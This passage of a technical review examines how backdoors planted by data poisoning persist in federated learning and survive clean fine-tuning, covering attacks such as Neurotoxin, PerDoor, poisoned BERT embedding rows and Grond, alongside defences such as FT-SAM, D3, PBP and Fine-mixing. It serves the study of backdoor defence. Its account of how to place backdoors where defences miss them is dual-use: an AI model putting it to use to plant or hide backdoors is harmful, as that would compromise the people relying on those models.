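The attacker returned throughout these runs, about every 10 rounds for news and every 20 for film reviews, so the table doesn't show how quickly a backdoor decays once the attacker leaves for good. In another test on film reviews, the attacker appeared about twice in 200 rounds, and backdoor accuracy was still above 90% at the end. How long the backdoor had lasted by then depends on when the last attack came.

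Yoo and Kwak also let the attacker poison the entire embedding table instead of only the trigger rows. This made the backdoor less effective and lowered clean accuracy. They infer that the backdoor had come to rely on other words' rows, which the honest clients' updates disturbed. The comparison supports the missing-gradient explanation, but because clean accuracy also fell, the two attacks differed in more than which rows they poisoned.

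### Parameters that vary little

*PerDoor* (Alam, Sarkar and Maniatakos, 2022) chooses parameters using a longer record of the shared model. Each time the server selects the attacker, the attacker saves a copy of the model. Once it has 20 or 30 copies, it computes how much each parameter varies between them. It then selects the parameters that vary little and also seem to contribute little to clean predictions. In the main tests, these were about 4.0 million of the network's 9.8 million parameters.

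Alam and colleagues then checked whether these parameters continued to change little. In the rounds after the attack, their average variance remained well below that of the other parameters, so their past behavior was useful for predicting their later behavior in this case. But the experiments used only one network and one dataset, CIFAR-10, and all clients had data from the same distribution. Prediction was probably easier than it would be if the data differed more between clients.

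Over 5,000 rounds, PerDoor's average backdoor accuracy was 10.5 times that of a single ordinary attack and 6.4 times that of repeated ordinary poisoning. These ratios compare average accuracy, not how long the backdoors lasted.

The attacks also used different triggers. The ordinary backdoors responded to a fixed cross, while PerDoor used adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image calculated to make a network misclassify it. Such perturbations can work on a model with no backdoor. Alam and colleagues found that they had "reasonable persistence" without PerDoor's parameter changes, though adding those changes raised the accuracy. Dao and colleagues saw the same problem with another attack that optimises its triggers, which succeeded up to 60% of the time before any poisoning.

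The sizes of the changes also cast doubt on the idea that the backdoor survived because honest training barely moved the chosen parameters. The attacker changed each parameter by at most 0.00001, but 99.7% of the chosen parameters had a variance of at least 0.00001 during the observation period. That variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.003, or 300 times the attacker's largest change. Training had not yet settled at that stage, so later movements may have been smaller. But if honest training continued to move these parameters much further than the attacker had, those movements must have left the combined effect of the attacker's small changes intact, which is closer to the orthogonality explanation.

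### How the three choices compare

| | Rare embedding rows | Neurotoxin | PerDoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for the choice | Word frequency in a general corpus | Size of the last combined update | Variance over 20 or 30 earlier models |
| Parameters open to the backdoor | One to three rows | 95% to 99% in the most durable versions | 41% |
| Clean gradient on them | Zero if the token is absent | Smaller than on the excluded weights | Not necessarily small |
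| Test after the attacker leaves | None in the main experiments | Lifespan in rounds | 5,000 rounds, with adversarial triggers |

Only the first attack places the backdoor in parameters that clean data may not update at all. PerDoor's criterion, low variance, is indirect because a parameter can receive large gradients that cancel out over several rounds and still meet it.

*STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) restricted the malicious update much further than Neurotoxin does, to the 5% to 25% of coordinates that had changed least. Four clients trained a model to detect unusual events in surveillance video, and the attacker taught it to ignore events in low light. The backdoor's success rate fell below 50% within the first 20-round measurement window in all 20 configurations.

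Kaur and colleagues emphasise that the backdoor's success rate was above 25% for an average of 336 rounds after intermittent attacks under ordinary averaging. By another of their measures, it fell below 25% for good after an average of 120 rounds. These figures are inconsistent unless one of the measures uses a smoothed curve. A detector without a backdoor would also miss some events in dark footage, so part of the remaining 20% to 25% may be ordinary error. The study has no unrestricted attack for comparison, so it cannot show whether the restriction helped.

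Other attacks last longer than Neurotoxin without targeting parameters that honest clients rarely update. *Chameleon* (2023) adapts the backdoor to related images in the honest clients' data. Under ordinary averaging, its backdoor lasted 661, 261 and 393 rounds at three levels of difference between clients, compared with 112, 230 and 214 for Neurotoxin. *SPA* (2025) aligns the backdoor with the model's internal features and reports a success rate above 90% for more than 900 rounds after the attack. Both results suggest that a backdoor can persist because honest training supports the features it uses.

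### Defences on the server

Because honest clients rarely update a rare token's row, an attack on that row is also easy to block. Suppose nine clients submit a change of zero and the attacker submits a large one. Averaging adds a tenth of the attacker's change to the shared model, but the median is zero whatever the attacker submits. Yoo and Kwak found that taking the median for each coordinate countered their attack, even when they used it only on the embedding layer. The defense made training take four to five times as long, and the backdoor became noticeably more effective when the attacker controlled 20% of clients.

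The median is less useful when the backdoor is in weights that honest clients also change. In Dao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, an ordinary fixed-pattern backdoor had a success rate of 59.5% under the median and 58.2% under the mean, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

Clipping the norm of each client's update does little against either kind of attack on rarely updated parameters. All of the Neurotoxin results were obtained with clipping in place, and an update that changes only a few embedding rows has a small enough norm that clipping barely shrinks it.

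Random noise is more promising in principle, because it also reaches weights that honest training rarely updates. When Zhang, Panda and colleagues added a little noise to every coordinate, Neurotoxin's lifespan fell from 70 rounds to 41, while that of ordinary poisoning fell from 17 to 13. They suggest that honest updates already act like noise on the ordinary backdoor, so extra noise affects it less. But Yoo and Kwak's rare-row backdoor still had an accuracy of about 75% under noise strong enough to harm performance on the clean task. A server could add stronger noise only to coordinates whose current gradients are small, but some of these may still matter to clean predictions.

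A defence can also discard changes to parameters that clean data rarely updates. SparseFed updates only the parameters with the largest combined changes, which are roughly the ones that Neurotoxin avoids. In tests by Zhang, Panda and colleagues, it weakened the attack but didn't stop it. This is probably because the server ranks the parameters after adding the attacker's contribution, so a large malicious change can get a rarely updated parameter selected.

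Detecting the malicious client is also difficult. *FedSurrogate* (2026) describes Neurotoxin as a harder case for defences that flag updates with an unusual direction or length. Many deployed systems use secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server to protect privacy. Such detectors can't work without individual updates, and the coordinate-wise median normally can't be computed without them either.

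### A single user with downloaded weights

An attacker who publishes a poisoned model usually can't observe the victim's updates. They have to guess which weights the victim will change, perhaps by fine-tuning on similar data, and can't correct the guess or plant the backdoor again later. In federated learning, the honest clients usually continue the task that the attacker has been observing. A victim who fine-tunes a published model may instead start a new task, where the errors are larger and different weights change most.

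The publisher does have an advantage. No averaging dilutes the backdoor before release, and the victim can't take a median over many clients' updates because there is only one training run.

The clients in the Neurotoxin and PerDoor experiments trained with stochastic gradient descent, while a single user will more often use Adam. Adam enlarges the effect of small but steady gradients, so Neurotoxin's mask may protect the backdoor less when the user trains with Adam.

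## How far clean fine-tuning moves a backdoored network

A defender usually fine-tunes a suspect network on a small set of clean examples for a task the network already performs well. A backdoor could then survive because the network's errors are too small to change any of its weights much. If the cause is instead gradient starvation, where clean data produces little gradient for particular parameters, the weights that hold the backdoor should move less than the other weights.

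### Gradients on backdoor-related units

*Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) compares units that respond strongly to a trigger with units that do not. The experiment used a CIFAR-10 classifier whose trigger was a fixed picture faintly blended into the whole image (the Blended attack). The network was fine-tuned for 100 epochs on clean images amounting to 5% of the training set. The attack success rate fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.4% to 92.5%.

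They ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much the trigger changes each unit's output. If $f_k(x)$ is the output of unit $k$ and $x_i^*$ is image $x_i$ with the trigger added, the trigger-activated change is

$$\text{TAC}_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl\|f_k(x_i)-f_k(x_i^*)\bigr\|.$$

On the first batch of fine-tuning, the gradients were very small for all units, which supports the view that the network had already fitted the data. Gradients for the backdoor-related units, those with high TAC, were not clearly smaller than gradients for units with low TAC.

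The evidence is thin, since it covers one attack, one layer and one batch of 256 images. Zhu and colleagues also found that the length of each unit's weight vector hardly changed over the whole run, but length is a poor measure of movement. If a vector of length 1 moves by 0.3 at right angles to itself, its new length is $\sqrt{1.09}\approx1.04$. Units with high TAC also tended to have larger weights, so they may have moved less relative to their size even if their gradients were no smaller than those of other units.

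Small errors on clean data can't alone explain why some backdoors survive fine-tuning and others don't. The same fine-tuning reduced the success rate of a patch trigger to 1.7% and that of slight image warping to 1.3%, but left two other attacks at 90% and 94%. All four networks had a clean accuracy of 92% to 93% before fine-tuning, so they had presumably fitted the clean data about equally well.

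Two other networks started with a clean accuracy of only 84.5%. Their attackers had left the labels unchanged, so they could poison only images of the target class. Each class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10 and the attackers poisoned 10% of the data, so apparently every training image of the target class contained the trigger. Clean images of that class were new to the network, and fine-tuning had errors to correct. Clean accuracy rose to about 90%, and the attack success rates fell from above 97% to 10.8% and 5.7%. The result fits the rival explanation, although training on these images also worked against the backdoor directly, because they showed the target class without the trigger. One of the two triggers, a fence-like pattern, had survived repairs with clean data in Zhang and colleagues' study of orthogonality, so the outcome probably depends on how the attacker trained the network.

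### Going further in the same direction

Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, asked what would happen if fine-tuning had gone further. They fine-tuned four backdoored networks on all the clean images available and drew a straight line from the starting weights $\theta_0$ through the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$:

$$\theta_t=\theta_0+t\,(\theta_1-\theta_0),\qquad 0\le t\le2.$$

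Training itself may have followed a curved path between the two points. From $t=0$ to $t=1$, the clean loss fell, but the backdoor loss stayed low for every attack except the patch trigger. Beyond $t=1$, the backdoor loss rose substantially and the attack success rate dropped, while the clean loss changed little.

Apart from any weight decay, a parameter that receives no clean gradient doesn't change during fine-tuning, so it has the same value everywhere on the line. The weights that disabled the backdoor beyond $t=1$ must therefore be ones that clean data had already moved. Fine-tuning moved them in a direction that weakens these backdoors, but not far enough. Some parameters that received no clean gradient may have helped store the backdoors, but they were not enough to keep them working.

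Wei and colleagues explain the rise with a second-order expansion. They assume that the gradient of the backdoor loss $L_b$ is zero at the starting weights. With $H$ as the matrix of second derivatives of $L_b$ there,

$$L_b(\theta_t)-L_b(\theta_0)\approx\frac{t^2}{2}(\theta_1-\theta_0)^{\top}H(\theta_1-\theta_0).$$

In a quadratic approximation around a minimum of the backdoor loss, doubling the distance the weights move quadruples the rise in loss. The conclusion that the loss grows as the weights move away assumes positive curvature along the fine-tuning direction, but the curvature at a minimum can also be zero. In that case, the approximation predicts no rise at any distance.

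An attacker can exploit this by training the backdoored network into a flat region of the loss. Wei and colleagues tested the patch trigger at three increasing levels of flatness. After ordinary fine-tuning, the attack succeeded 26%, 33% and 71% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the same trigger without this training. Flatness can therefore make a backdoor persist even when the trigger stays the same, though the training may also have moved the backdoor to other weights.

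### The same layer and a different optimiser

In *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2023), ordinary fine-tuning on about 1% of the data reduced the success rate of the Blended attack from 100% to 4.8%. Zhu and colleagues found a success rate of 88% after fine-tuning with the same proportion of clean data, the same architecture, 100 epochs and a learning rate of 0.01. The two studies may have differed in other settings, such as batch size or weight decay.

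Clean accuracy fell by 6.5 points in Karim and colleagues' test and by 1.4 points in Zhu and colleagues', so the first network probably moved much further. The largest curvature of its clean loss also fell from 716 to 4.7, which suggests that it reached a very different region of parameter space. Kurita and colleagues found that a higher learning rate damages backdoors, perhaps because it also moves the network further.

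Karim and colleagues then trained only the final classification layer. Ordinary gradient descent left the attack success rate at 97.3%, but their method, natural gradient fine-tuning, reduced it to 0.4%, with a clean accuracy of 91.2%. The update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha F^{-1}\nabla L,$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $F$, the Fisher information matrix, averages the products of the individual examples' gradients. If all gradients shrink by a factor of 1,000, $F$ shrinks by a factor of a million. The step then grows by a factor of 1,000, unless the software adds a constant to $F$ to limit it. The method can therefore take large steps even when the network already fits the data.

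Both runs trained the same layer on clean data and froze the layers below it, so units that detected the trigger could keep doing so. The clean gradient must have reached enough of the classifier's weights to remove the backdoor, but ordinary gradient descent applied that gradient ineffectively. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how far the weights moved, because multiplying by $F^{-1}$ also changes the direction of the step, and the new method adds a penalty that keeps weights important to the clean task near their original values.

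### Moving the network away from its starting weights

Zhu and colleagues' repair, FT-SAM, uses sharpness-aware minimisation. At each step, it looks for a small change $\epsilon$ to the weights that increases the clean loss $L$ as much as possible, and then trains the network to have a low loss even after that change:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|T_w^{-1}\epsilon\|\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon),\qquad T_w=\operatorname{diag}(|w_1|,\ldots,|w_d|).$$

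To first order, with $g$ as the clean gradient, the change to weight $i$ is

$$\epsilon_i=\rho\,\frac{w_i^2\,g_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2g_j^2}}.$$

The optimiser computes a new gradient at $w+\epsilon$ and applies it to the original weights. The limit $\rho$ sets the size of $\epsilon$ even when the clean errors are small, which helps training leave a region where the network already fits the data. The factor $w_i^2$ changes larger weights more, and Zhu and colleagues had found that these weights were associated with the backdoor.

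If $g_i=0$, though, $\epsilon_i$ is also zero, so FT-SAM doesn't perturb the weight. The weight then gets a gradient only if changes to other weights make clean inputs use it. This can happen to a dormant unit, but not to the embedding row of a token absent from the clean data in a model with untied input and output embeddings.

With 5% clean data, FT-SAM reduced the average attack success rate over ten attacks from 95.7% to 2.5%, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 38.8%. With FT-SAM, average clean accuracy rose slightly, from 91.2% to 92.1%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes, FT-SAM reduced the average attack success rate from 89.6% to 1.2%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 56.4% to 52.2%.

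Distance-Driven Detoxification (D3), the repair that Wei and colleagues propose, makes distance the objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\ -\|\theta_s-\theta_{0,s}\|+\lambda\max\bigl(0,\,L(\theta)-\tau\bigr).$$

Here $\theta_s$ is a chosen subset of the weights, by default the linear layers, and $\theta_{0,s}$ holds their starting values. The method keeps the length of $\theta_s$ fixed, because otherwise scaling the weights could increase the distance without changing any prediction. If $r$ is that length and $\varphi$ is the angle between the old and new weights, the squared distance is $2r^2(1-\cos\varphi)$, so the weights can move away from their starting values only by rotating. The penalty applies only when the clean loss exceeds $\tau=0.1$, which corresponds to about 90% confidence in the correct label.

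Changing $\lambda$ roughly tests the effect of distance, because a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on clean accuracy and less on moving away from the backdoored weights. As Wei and colleagues raised it from 1 to 40, the Blended attack's success rate after the repair rose from 0.1% to 23.4%, and clean accuracy rose from 90.2% to 92.8%. D3 still reduced the success rate to 0.2% when the clean data was 2,500 computer-generated images instead of real photographs from the original dataset.

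The Blended attack appears in several of these studies. Each cell gives the attack success rate and then clean accuracy:

| Repair and study | Clean data | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-SAM, Zhu and colleagues | 5% | 97.7%, 93.4% | 82.2%, 92.5% | 4.9%, 92.4% |
| D3, Wei and colleagues | 5% | 99.9%, 93.5% | 96.1%, 92.8% | 0.2%, 92.3% |
| Natural gradient on the classifier, Karim and colleagues | about 1% | 100%, 94.1% | 4.8%, 87.6% | 0.4%, 91.2% |

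D3 also did much better than FT-SAM against the attacker who prepared a flat region. At the highest level of flatness, the patch trigger's success rate was 1.2% after D3 and 55% after FT-SAM.

### Noise that activates the backdoor on clean inputs

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) write in *BAN* that clean fine-tuning fails because it does not activate the backdoor. This explanation is closer to gradient starvation, but they do not measure gradients to support it. Their repair adds noise to the units so that clean images do activate the backdoor.

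The method multiplies each unit's incoming weights by $1+\delta$ and its bias by $1+\xi$, and chooses the noise, within a limit, to increase the clean loss as much as possible. In a backdoored network, this noise makes many clean images from other classes look like the target class. Fine-tuning then minimises

$$L(w,b)+\lambda_2\,L\bigl((1+\delta)\odot w,\ (1+\xi)\odot b\bigr),$$

so the network learns to give correct labels both with and without the noise.

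The noise can give a dormant ReLU unit a gradient. Suppose the weighted input to a unit on some clean image is $p>0$ and its bias is $-q$, with $p<q$, so the unit is off. If both kinds of noise can reach $\epsilon$ in either direction, the unit can switch on when

$$\frac{p}{q}>\frac{1-\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}.$$

For $\epsilon=0.3$, an input at 54% of the threshold is enough to turn a unit on. A unit whose weighted input is negative on every clean image stays off unless the noise in earlier layers changes that input.

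Xu and colleagues compared this repair with plain fine-tuning at the same settings, using 5% clean data that the network had not seen in training:

| Trigger | Before | Plain fine-tuning | With neuron noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 99.4%, 93.4% | 87.8%, 92.9% | 2.0%, 92.1% |
| Blended picture | 100%, 94.6% | 99.99%, 93.1% | 4.1%, 92.7% |
| Slight warping | 99.4%, 93.6% | 1.1%, 93.1% | 0.9%, 92.1% |
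| Different pattern for each input | 97.9%, 93.2% | 0.5%, 94.1% | 1.5%, 92.8% |
| Reduced colour depth | 99.9%, 94.3% | 4.5%, 93.9% | 2.6%, 92.5% |

The results for the first two triggers are what we would expect if clean images had failed to activate the backdoor. But the noise also raises the loss, which increases gradients throughout the network, so the repair would also work if the original problem was that every weight moved too little. A better test would compare this noise with noise that raises the clean loss equally without activating the backdoor. Plain fine-tuning removed the other three backdoors, even though the network rarely shows them on clean data.

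The patch trigger's 87.8% also depends on the fine-tuning settings. Xu and colleagues trained for 25 epochs at a learning rate of 0.005, which they chose to keep the network close to its existing solution. In Zhu and colleagues' longer run at twice the learning rate, plain fine-tuning reduced a patch backdoor to 1.7%. The networks were not identical, but a gap this large suggests that backdoors reported as "surviving fine-tuning" sometimes survive because the run was short or used a low learning rate.

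### Networks that return to the backdoor

Moving a network away from its backdoored state does not help if clean training moves it back. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) report in *PBP* that fine-tuned malware detectors often converged back to the backdoored function, even though the data contained no triggers. The trigger here is a set of features that makes the detector label a malicious program as benign.

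Their comparison includes two repairs that replace the final classification layer with random weights. One then trains the whole network, and the other freezes the new layer and trains the rest. It also includes Feature Shift Tuning, which Min, Qin and colleagues proposed in 2023 and which pushes the classifier's weights away from their original values during fine-tuning. These are the attack success rates on Android programs, with clean data equal to 10% of the training set:

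| Share of training data poisoned | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | New classifier, train everything | New classifier, freeze it | Feature Shift Tuning | PBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 82.9% | 81.5% | 82.4% | 70.4% | 81.1% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.1% | 98.8% | 13.3% |
| 2% | 99.5% | 100% | 56.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 4.7% |
| 5% | 99.7% | 100% | 99.9% | 56.1% | 1.9% | 0.9% |

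A classifier with random weights starts far from the old one and has large errors to correct, but in three of four cases, the attack still succeeded almost as often as before when the whole network was then fine-tuned. The lower layers probably still gave triggered malware nearly the same internal vector as benign programs, so the new classifier learned from clean data to label both as benign. Yao and colleagues' face-recognition attack relied on the same effect. Feature Shift Tuning worked well when the attacker had poisoned at least 2% of the data, and it kept clean accuracy close to the original 98.6%, but it failed at the lower poisoning rates.

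PBP changes weights throughout the network. The defender first trains a new network on clean data while matching the average and variance of each layer's activations to those of the backdoored network. The weights with the largest gradients in this exercise become suspects. The defender then adds random noise to all the backdoored network's weights and fine-tunes it, alternating ordinary steps with steps that reverse the update for the suspects:

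$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,m\odot\nabla L,\qquad m_i=\begin{cases}-1&\text{if weight } i \text{ is a suspect,}\\ 1&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Reversing a gradient of zero gives zero, so the reversal step can't change a weight that receives no gradient. The initial noise can, because its size doesn't depend on any gradient. PBP's results combine the noise and the reversal, so they don't show how much the noise contributes by itself.

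PBP reduced clean accuracy on the Android programs from about 98.6% to between 96.6% and 96.9%. Nguyen and colleagues then trained the repaired detectors on clean data for another 20 epochs. Clean accuracy rose to between 97.5% and 98.2%. The attack success rate stayed below 9% at all four poisoning levels, so clean training did not bring the backdoor back during those 20 epochs.

On Windows, PBP reduced the attack success rate from about 99% to between 15% and 18%, while every other repair left it above 99%. These results are harder to interpret because the trigger consists of features typical of benign programs, and it got malware past even a clean detector up to 90% of the time. Much of the attack success that remained after ordinary fine-tuning may therefore not have come from a planted backdoor. PBP's rate is also far below the clean detector's, which suggests that PBP made the detector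 more likely to label any program malware, and Nguyen and colleagues do report more false alarms.

### Defences that target individual units

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 attacks on image networks against nine defences that prune or fine-tune the network. On CIFAR-10, every attack failed against at least one defence. FT-SAM, a fine-tuning defence, held every attack's success rate to 24% or less with 1% clean data. It was less reliable on a 200-class set of larger photographs, where three of eight attacks kept success rates of 76% or more.

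The pruning results suggest that dormancy is a poor guide to where backdoors are. Fine-pruning, which relies on dormancy, left six of the 12 attacks with success rates above 90%. Adversarial neuron pruning perturbs the weights, much as BAN's noise does, to find units where this strongly affects the clean loss. It left no attack above 68%, although it had a fifth as much clean data.

One of the attacks comes close to the ideal case for gradient starvation. It stores the backdoor in a path of one neuron in each layer except the last. Ordinary fine-tuning still reduced its success rate from 100% to 10.1%, about chance level for ten classes. If clean images don't activate those neurons, the neurons' weights received no gradient, so changes to other weights must have disabled the path.

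Feature Shift Tuning left the Blended attack's success rate at 100% in these tests, whereas D3 had reduced it to 0.2%. Both methods push the classifier away from its original weights, so doing that does not guarantee that the backdoor is removed. However, the two methods were tested on different networks, and D3 had five times as much clean data.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also deleted the units with the highest TAC. For each of ten attacks, they found a threshold at which this removed the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high. A defender can't do this without knowing the trigger, but the result shows that these backdoors depended on a limited number of units that the clean task didn't need.

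The paper's own attack, Grond, avoids this weakness by spreading the backdoor across many units. After every training epoch, the attacker finds units that could amplify their input unusually strongly and resets their weights to the layer's average, which keeps the backdoor from concentrating in a few prominent units. The trigger is a faint perturbation that contains features of the target class.

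Grond's success rate started at 98.0%. It averaged 91.7% after the four pruning defences and 93.4% after the five fine-tuning defences, and even FT-SAM left it at 80.1%. The trigger alone doesn't explain this persistence, although some perturbations of this kind can fool a network that has no backdoor. On a second architecture, FT-SAM reduced the success rate to 2.4% when the attacker used the same trigger without the resets, but only to 92.0% with them. Neither D3 nor BAN's fine-tuning was tested against Grond, so it is unclear whether either would do better.

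When the researchers deleted Grond's high-TAC units, clean accuracy fell along with the backdoor. Clean images evidently use those units, so the units should receive gradients during clean fine-tuning. Grond's persistence is therefore better explained by overlap between the backdoor and the clean task than by a lack of clean gradients.

### The cost of changing unused parameters

A defender could try to repair starved parameters directly, by deleting or resetting whatever the clean data do not use. But a parameter that is unused on a small clean set may serve legitimate inputs that happen to be missing from it. If a type of input makes up a fraction $p$ of normal use, a random sample of $n$ examples contains none of them with probability

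$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}.$$

In Nguyen and colleagues' Android data, a small clean set can easily miss an entire malware family. The 149,534 programs include malware from 400 families, which average 37 programs each, or about 0.025% of the data. A family of that size would be absent from a random clean set of 983 programs, the smallest they tested, about 78% of the time. Most families are probably smaller than average, because the largest has 2,897 programs.

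The damage would be hard to detect from clean accuracy. If a repair made the detector miss every program in an average-sized family, overall accuracy would fall by about 0.025 percentage points, far less than the two-point drop that PBP caused. The problem was larger in Wang and colleagues' language models, where deleting experts with below-average usage made ordinary answers much worse.

Further fine-tuning on the same clean set may not repair such damage, because the parameters the network used for inputs missing from that set may still receive no gradient.

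## Finding and repairing poisoned token embeddings

A defender who suspects a dormant unit usually doesn't know which input would activate it. Rare tokens are easier to check because the model comes with a finite vocabulary, so the defender can insert every entry into ordinary text and watch the output.

### Testing every token

Kurita and colleagues proposed a test for finding trigger words alongside their attack. The defender inserts each word in the vocabulary into the same set of sentences and measures its attack success rate, as if it were the trigger. The researchers plotted this rate against the word's frequency in a corpus of books. A common word such as "wonderful" may flip some negative reviews to positive because it expresses praise, but a meaningless string that flips nearly all of them is suspicious. Yang and colleagues, who stored a backdoor in a single embedding row, suggested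 a similar check on rare words.

With 30,000 tokens and 100 sentences, the defender has to run the model

$$30{,}000\times100=3{,}000{,}000$$

times. At 1,000 short sentences per second, a modest speed for a model the size of BERT, this takes 50 minutes. A first pass with ten sentences per token would take five minutes. If the defender kept only the tokens that flipped at least eight of the ten, a trigger that works 95% of the time would pass with 99% probability. A trigger that works 58% of the time, like the one in Kurita and colleagues' spam experiment, would pass only 13% of the time.

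This scan misses any trigger that needs two tokens together. Testing all 450 million pairs on 100 sentences each would take 45 billion runs, or about 17 months at the same speed.

In Kurita and colleagues' plots for film reviews and offensive tweets, the five triggers stood apart from other rare words. They were harder to pick out for spam, where the attack was weaker. The spam attack also inserted 30 trigger words into each email, so a scan that inserts only one copy of a word might detect even less.

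The scan measures what the attacker wants to maximise, so a complete scan of the finished classifier will find any single-token backdoor that works reliably on ordinary sentences, wherever in the network it is stored. But the defender has to test whole words as well as tokens. Kurita and colleagues also used the names of five companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, as triggers, and these flipped the classifier's label for every negative review. If the tokeniser splits such a name into fragments, a scan of single tokens never inserts the complete trigger.

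The test also needs a small set of possible outputs. A model that writes free text has no fixed list of labels, so the defender must first decide what kind of change counts as suspicious. A pretrained model without a task-specific output layer has no labels.

### Resetting rows to a trusted original

Many published classifiers start from a well-known model that anyone can download from its original source. In *Fine-mixing*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) used the original model to repair backdoored versions of BERT. They assumed that the official BERT weights were clean and that the attacker had added the backdoor while fine-tuning them.

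Their Embedding Purification step compares the two embedding tables row by row. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between word $i$'s row in the suspect model and its row in the original, and let $f_i$ be the word's frequency in a large corpus. The score is

$$\frac{\|\delta_i\|_2}{\log\max(f_i,20)}.$$

The score divides by the logarithm of a word's frequency because ordinary training moves the rows of common words further. The minimum of 20 prevents very rare words from getting extremely high scores. In one poisoned film-review classifier, the trigger scored 0.44 and every other word scored below 0.1. The defender resets the 200 highest-scoring rows, about 0.7% of BERT's vocabulary, to their original values.

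In a classifier, the embedding row of a token absent from the training data gets no gradient, so clean training barely changes it. A large change therefore means that someone edited the row or trained on text containing the token. Resetting the row to its original value loses nothing, because clean training would have left it there. Yang and colleagues kept the length of the poisoned row unchanged, but that doesn't hide it from a comparison with the original. A row that turns by 90 degrees without changing length moves about 1.4 times its length.

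Fine-mixing itself repairs the rest of the network. The defender keeps a random share of the suspect weights, often around 20%, and resets the others to their original values. Fine-tuning on 64 clean sentences then restores most of the lost accuracy. A selective version keeps the weights that differ most from their original values instead of a random share.

These are the attack success rates on SST-2 for two attacks that alter the trigger's row, each of which started at 100%:

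| Attack | Random mixing | Random mixing and row reset | Selective mixing | Selective mixing and row reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One optimised row | 44.6% | 14.3% | 100% | 13.6% |
| Embedding surgery | 11.7% | 14.6% | 5.0% | 11.9% |

The result for selective mixing is 100% because it keeps the weights that changed most, including the optimised row. Resetting that row then removes most of the backdoor, which is good evidence that the row was necessary for this attack, although the mixing had also changed the other layers. The reset did not help against embedding surgery, perhaps because the attacker had also trained the rest of the network.

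Across seven attacks on SST-2, the full method reduced the average attack success rate from 100% to 16.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.7% to 89.5%. On IMDb and Amazon reviews, the average success rates fell to 17.9% and 12.0%. Plain fine-tuning on the same 64 sentences left them at nearly 100%, but this is a weak comparison because the fine-tuning set was so small. *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel* (2023) later reported an average success rate of 23.6% across four datasets for its own method of choosing which weights to restore, compared with 36.5% for Fine-mixing.

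The row reset was much less effective when the backdoor had been trained into the whole network. When Zhang and colleagues combined the reset with fine-pruning, without mixing, two word-triggered backdoors planted by ordinary poisoning still succeeded 100% of the time. The average success rate over all seven attacks was 62%, which is what we would expect if the three attacks aimed at embeddings had dropped to about 11% and the other four hadn't weakened.

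If the later layers have learned to respond to a token, restoring its original embedding row doesn't stop them, because that row still identifies the token. Khilar's backdoors likewise worked with an unchanged embedding table.

An attacker can also deliberately keep the trigger's embedding row close to the original. When Zhang and colleagues penalised changes to that row during poisoning, the attack still succeeded 21.9% of the time after random mixing with the row reset, and 59.5% of the time after selective mixing. Random mixing is harder to plan for because the attacker can't know which weights the defender will keep.

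Models for tasks that compare two sentences were harder to repair. On one set of paired questions, a backdoor triggered by an inserted sentence still succeeded 88.7% of the time after mixing and fine-tuning on 64 examples. With 512 examples, the rate fell to 37.8%. Clean accuracy dropped by about ten points in both cases.

### Exposing the trigger with the poisoned data

A defender who has the suspect training data can find trigger tokens without a trusted scan of every row, because the trigger's row receives a gradient when the data are poisoned. In *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained only BERT's embedding layer on poisoned data and measured how far each row moved.

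Training moved the embedding rows for trigger words further than other rows. With a single-word trigger, the gap was almost 0.1 when only the embeddings were trained, but about 0.01 when the whole network was trained. When the other layers are frozen, training can store the connection between the trigger and the attacker's label only in the embeddings.

How far a trigger's embedding moves depends on more than how often the trigger appears. The researchers inserted the trigger into 10% of the examples in two datasets and changed the labels in only one of them. The trigger's embedding moved much further when trained on the dataset with changed labels, presumably because those examples pushed it in a consistent direction.

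The full method searches for suspicious tokens in three rounds:

1. Train the embedding layer with the rest of the network frozen, and flag the rows that move most.
2. Repeat this with a reduced network that has only the embeddings and the classification layer.
3. Remove the tokens flagged in the second round from the data and train the reduced network again, to find less obvious triggers.

The paper is unclear about how many tokens each round flags. Its text implies about 15 of BERT's 30,522, while its pseudocode implies about 1,500.

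For each flagged token, the defender then replaces the coordinates that changed most with those of the padding token, a filler that carries no meaning. The printed threshold for replacing a coordinate is the average distance moved by a whole row. This is odd because in a row of 768 coordinates that all change equally, each changes by only about 1/28 of the row's total distance. Jiang and colleagues may have used an average per coordinate in practice. They then fine-tuned the repaired model briefly on clean data.

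These are the results on SST-2, with the attack success rate followed by clean accuracy:

| Trigger | No defence | Backdoor Token Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100%, 91.1% | 6.0%, 90.4% |
| Inserted sentence | 100%, 91.1% | 5.5%, 90.7% |
| Writing style | 54.7%, 90.4% | 6.8%, 90.4% |
| Sentence structure | 90.5%, 90.7% | 24.4%, 90.6% |

The first three rates are about as low as those of a clean classifier in other SST-2 experiments. The method also worked against a sentence trigger in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, reducing the attack's success rate to 5.2%. For the structural trigger on news headlines, the success rate was still 37.4%, much worse than the 3.9% achieved by a defence that removes suspicious training examples. But that defence lowered clean accuracy by more than three points.

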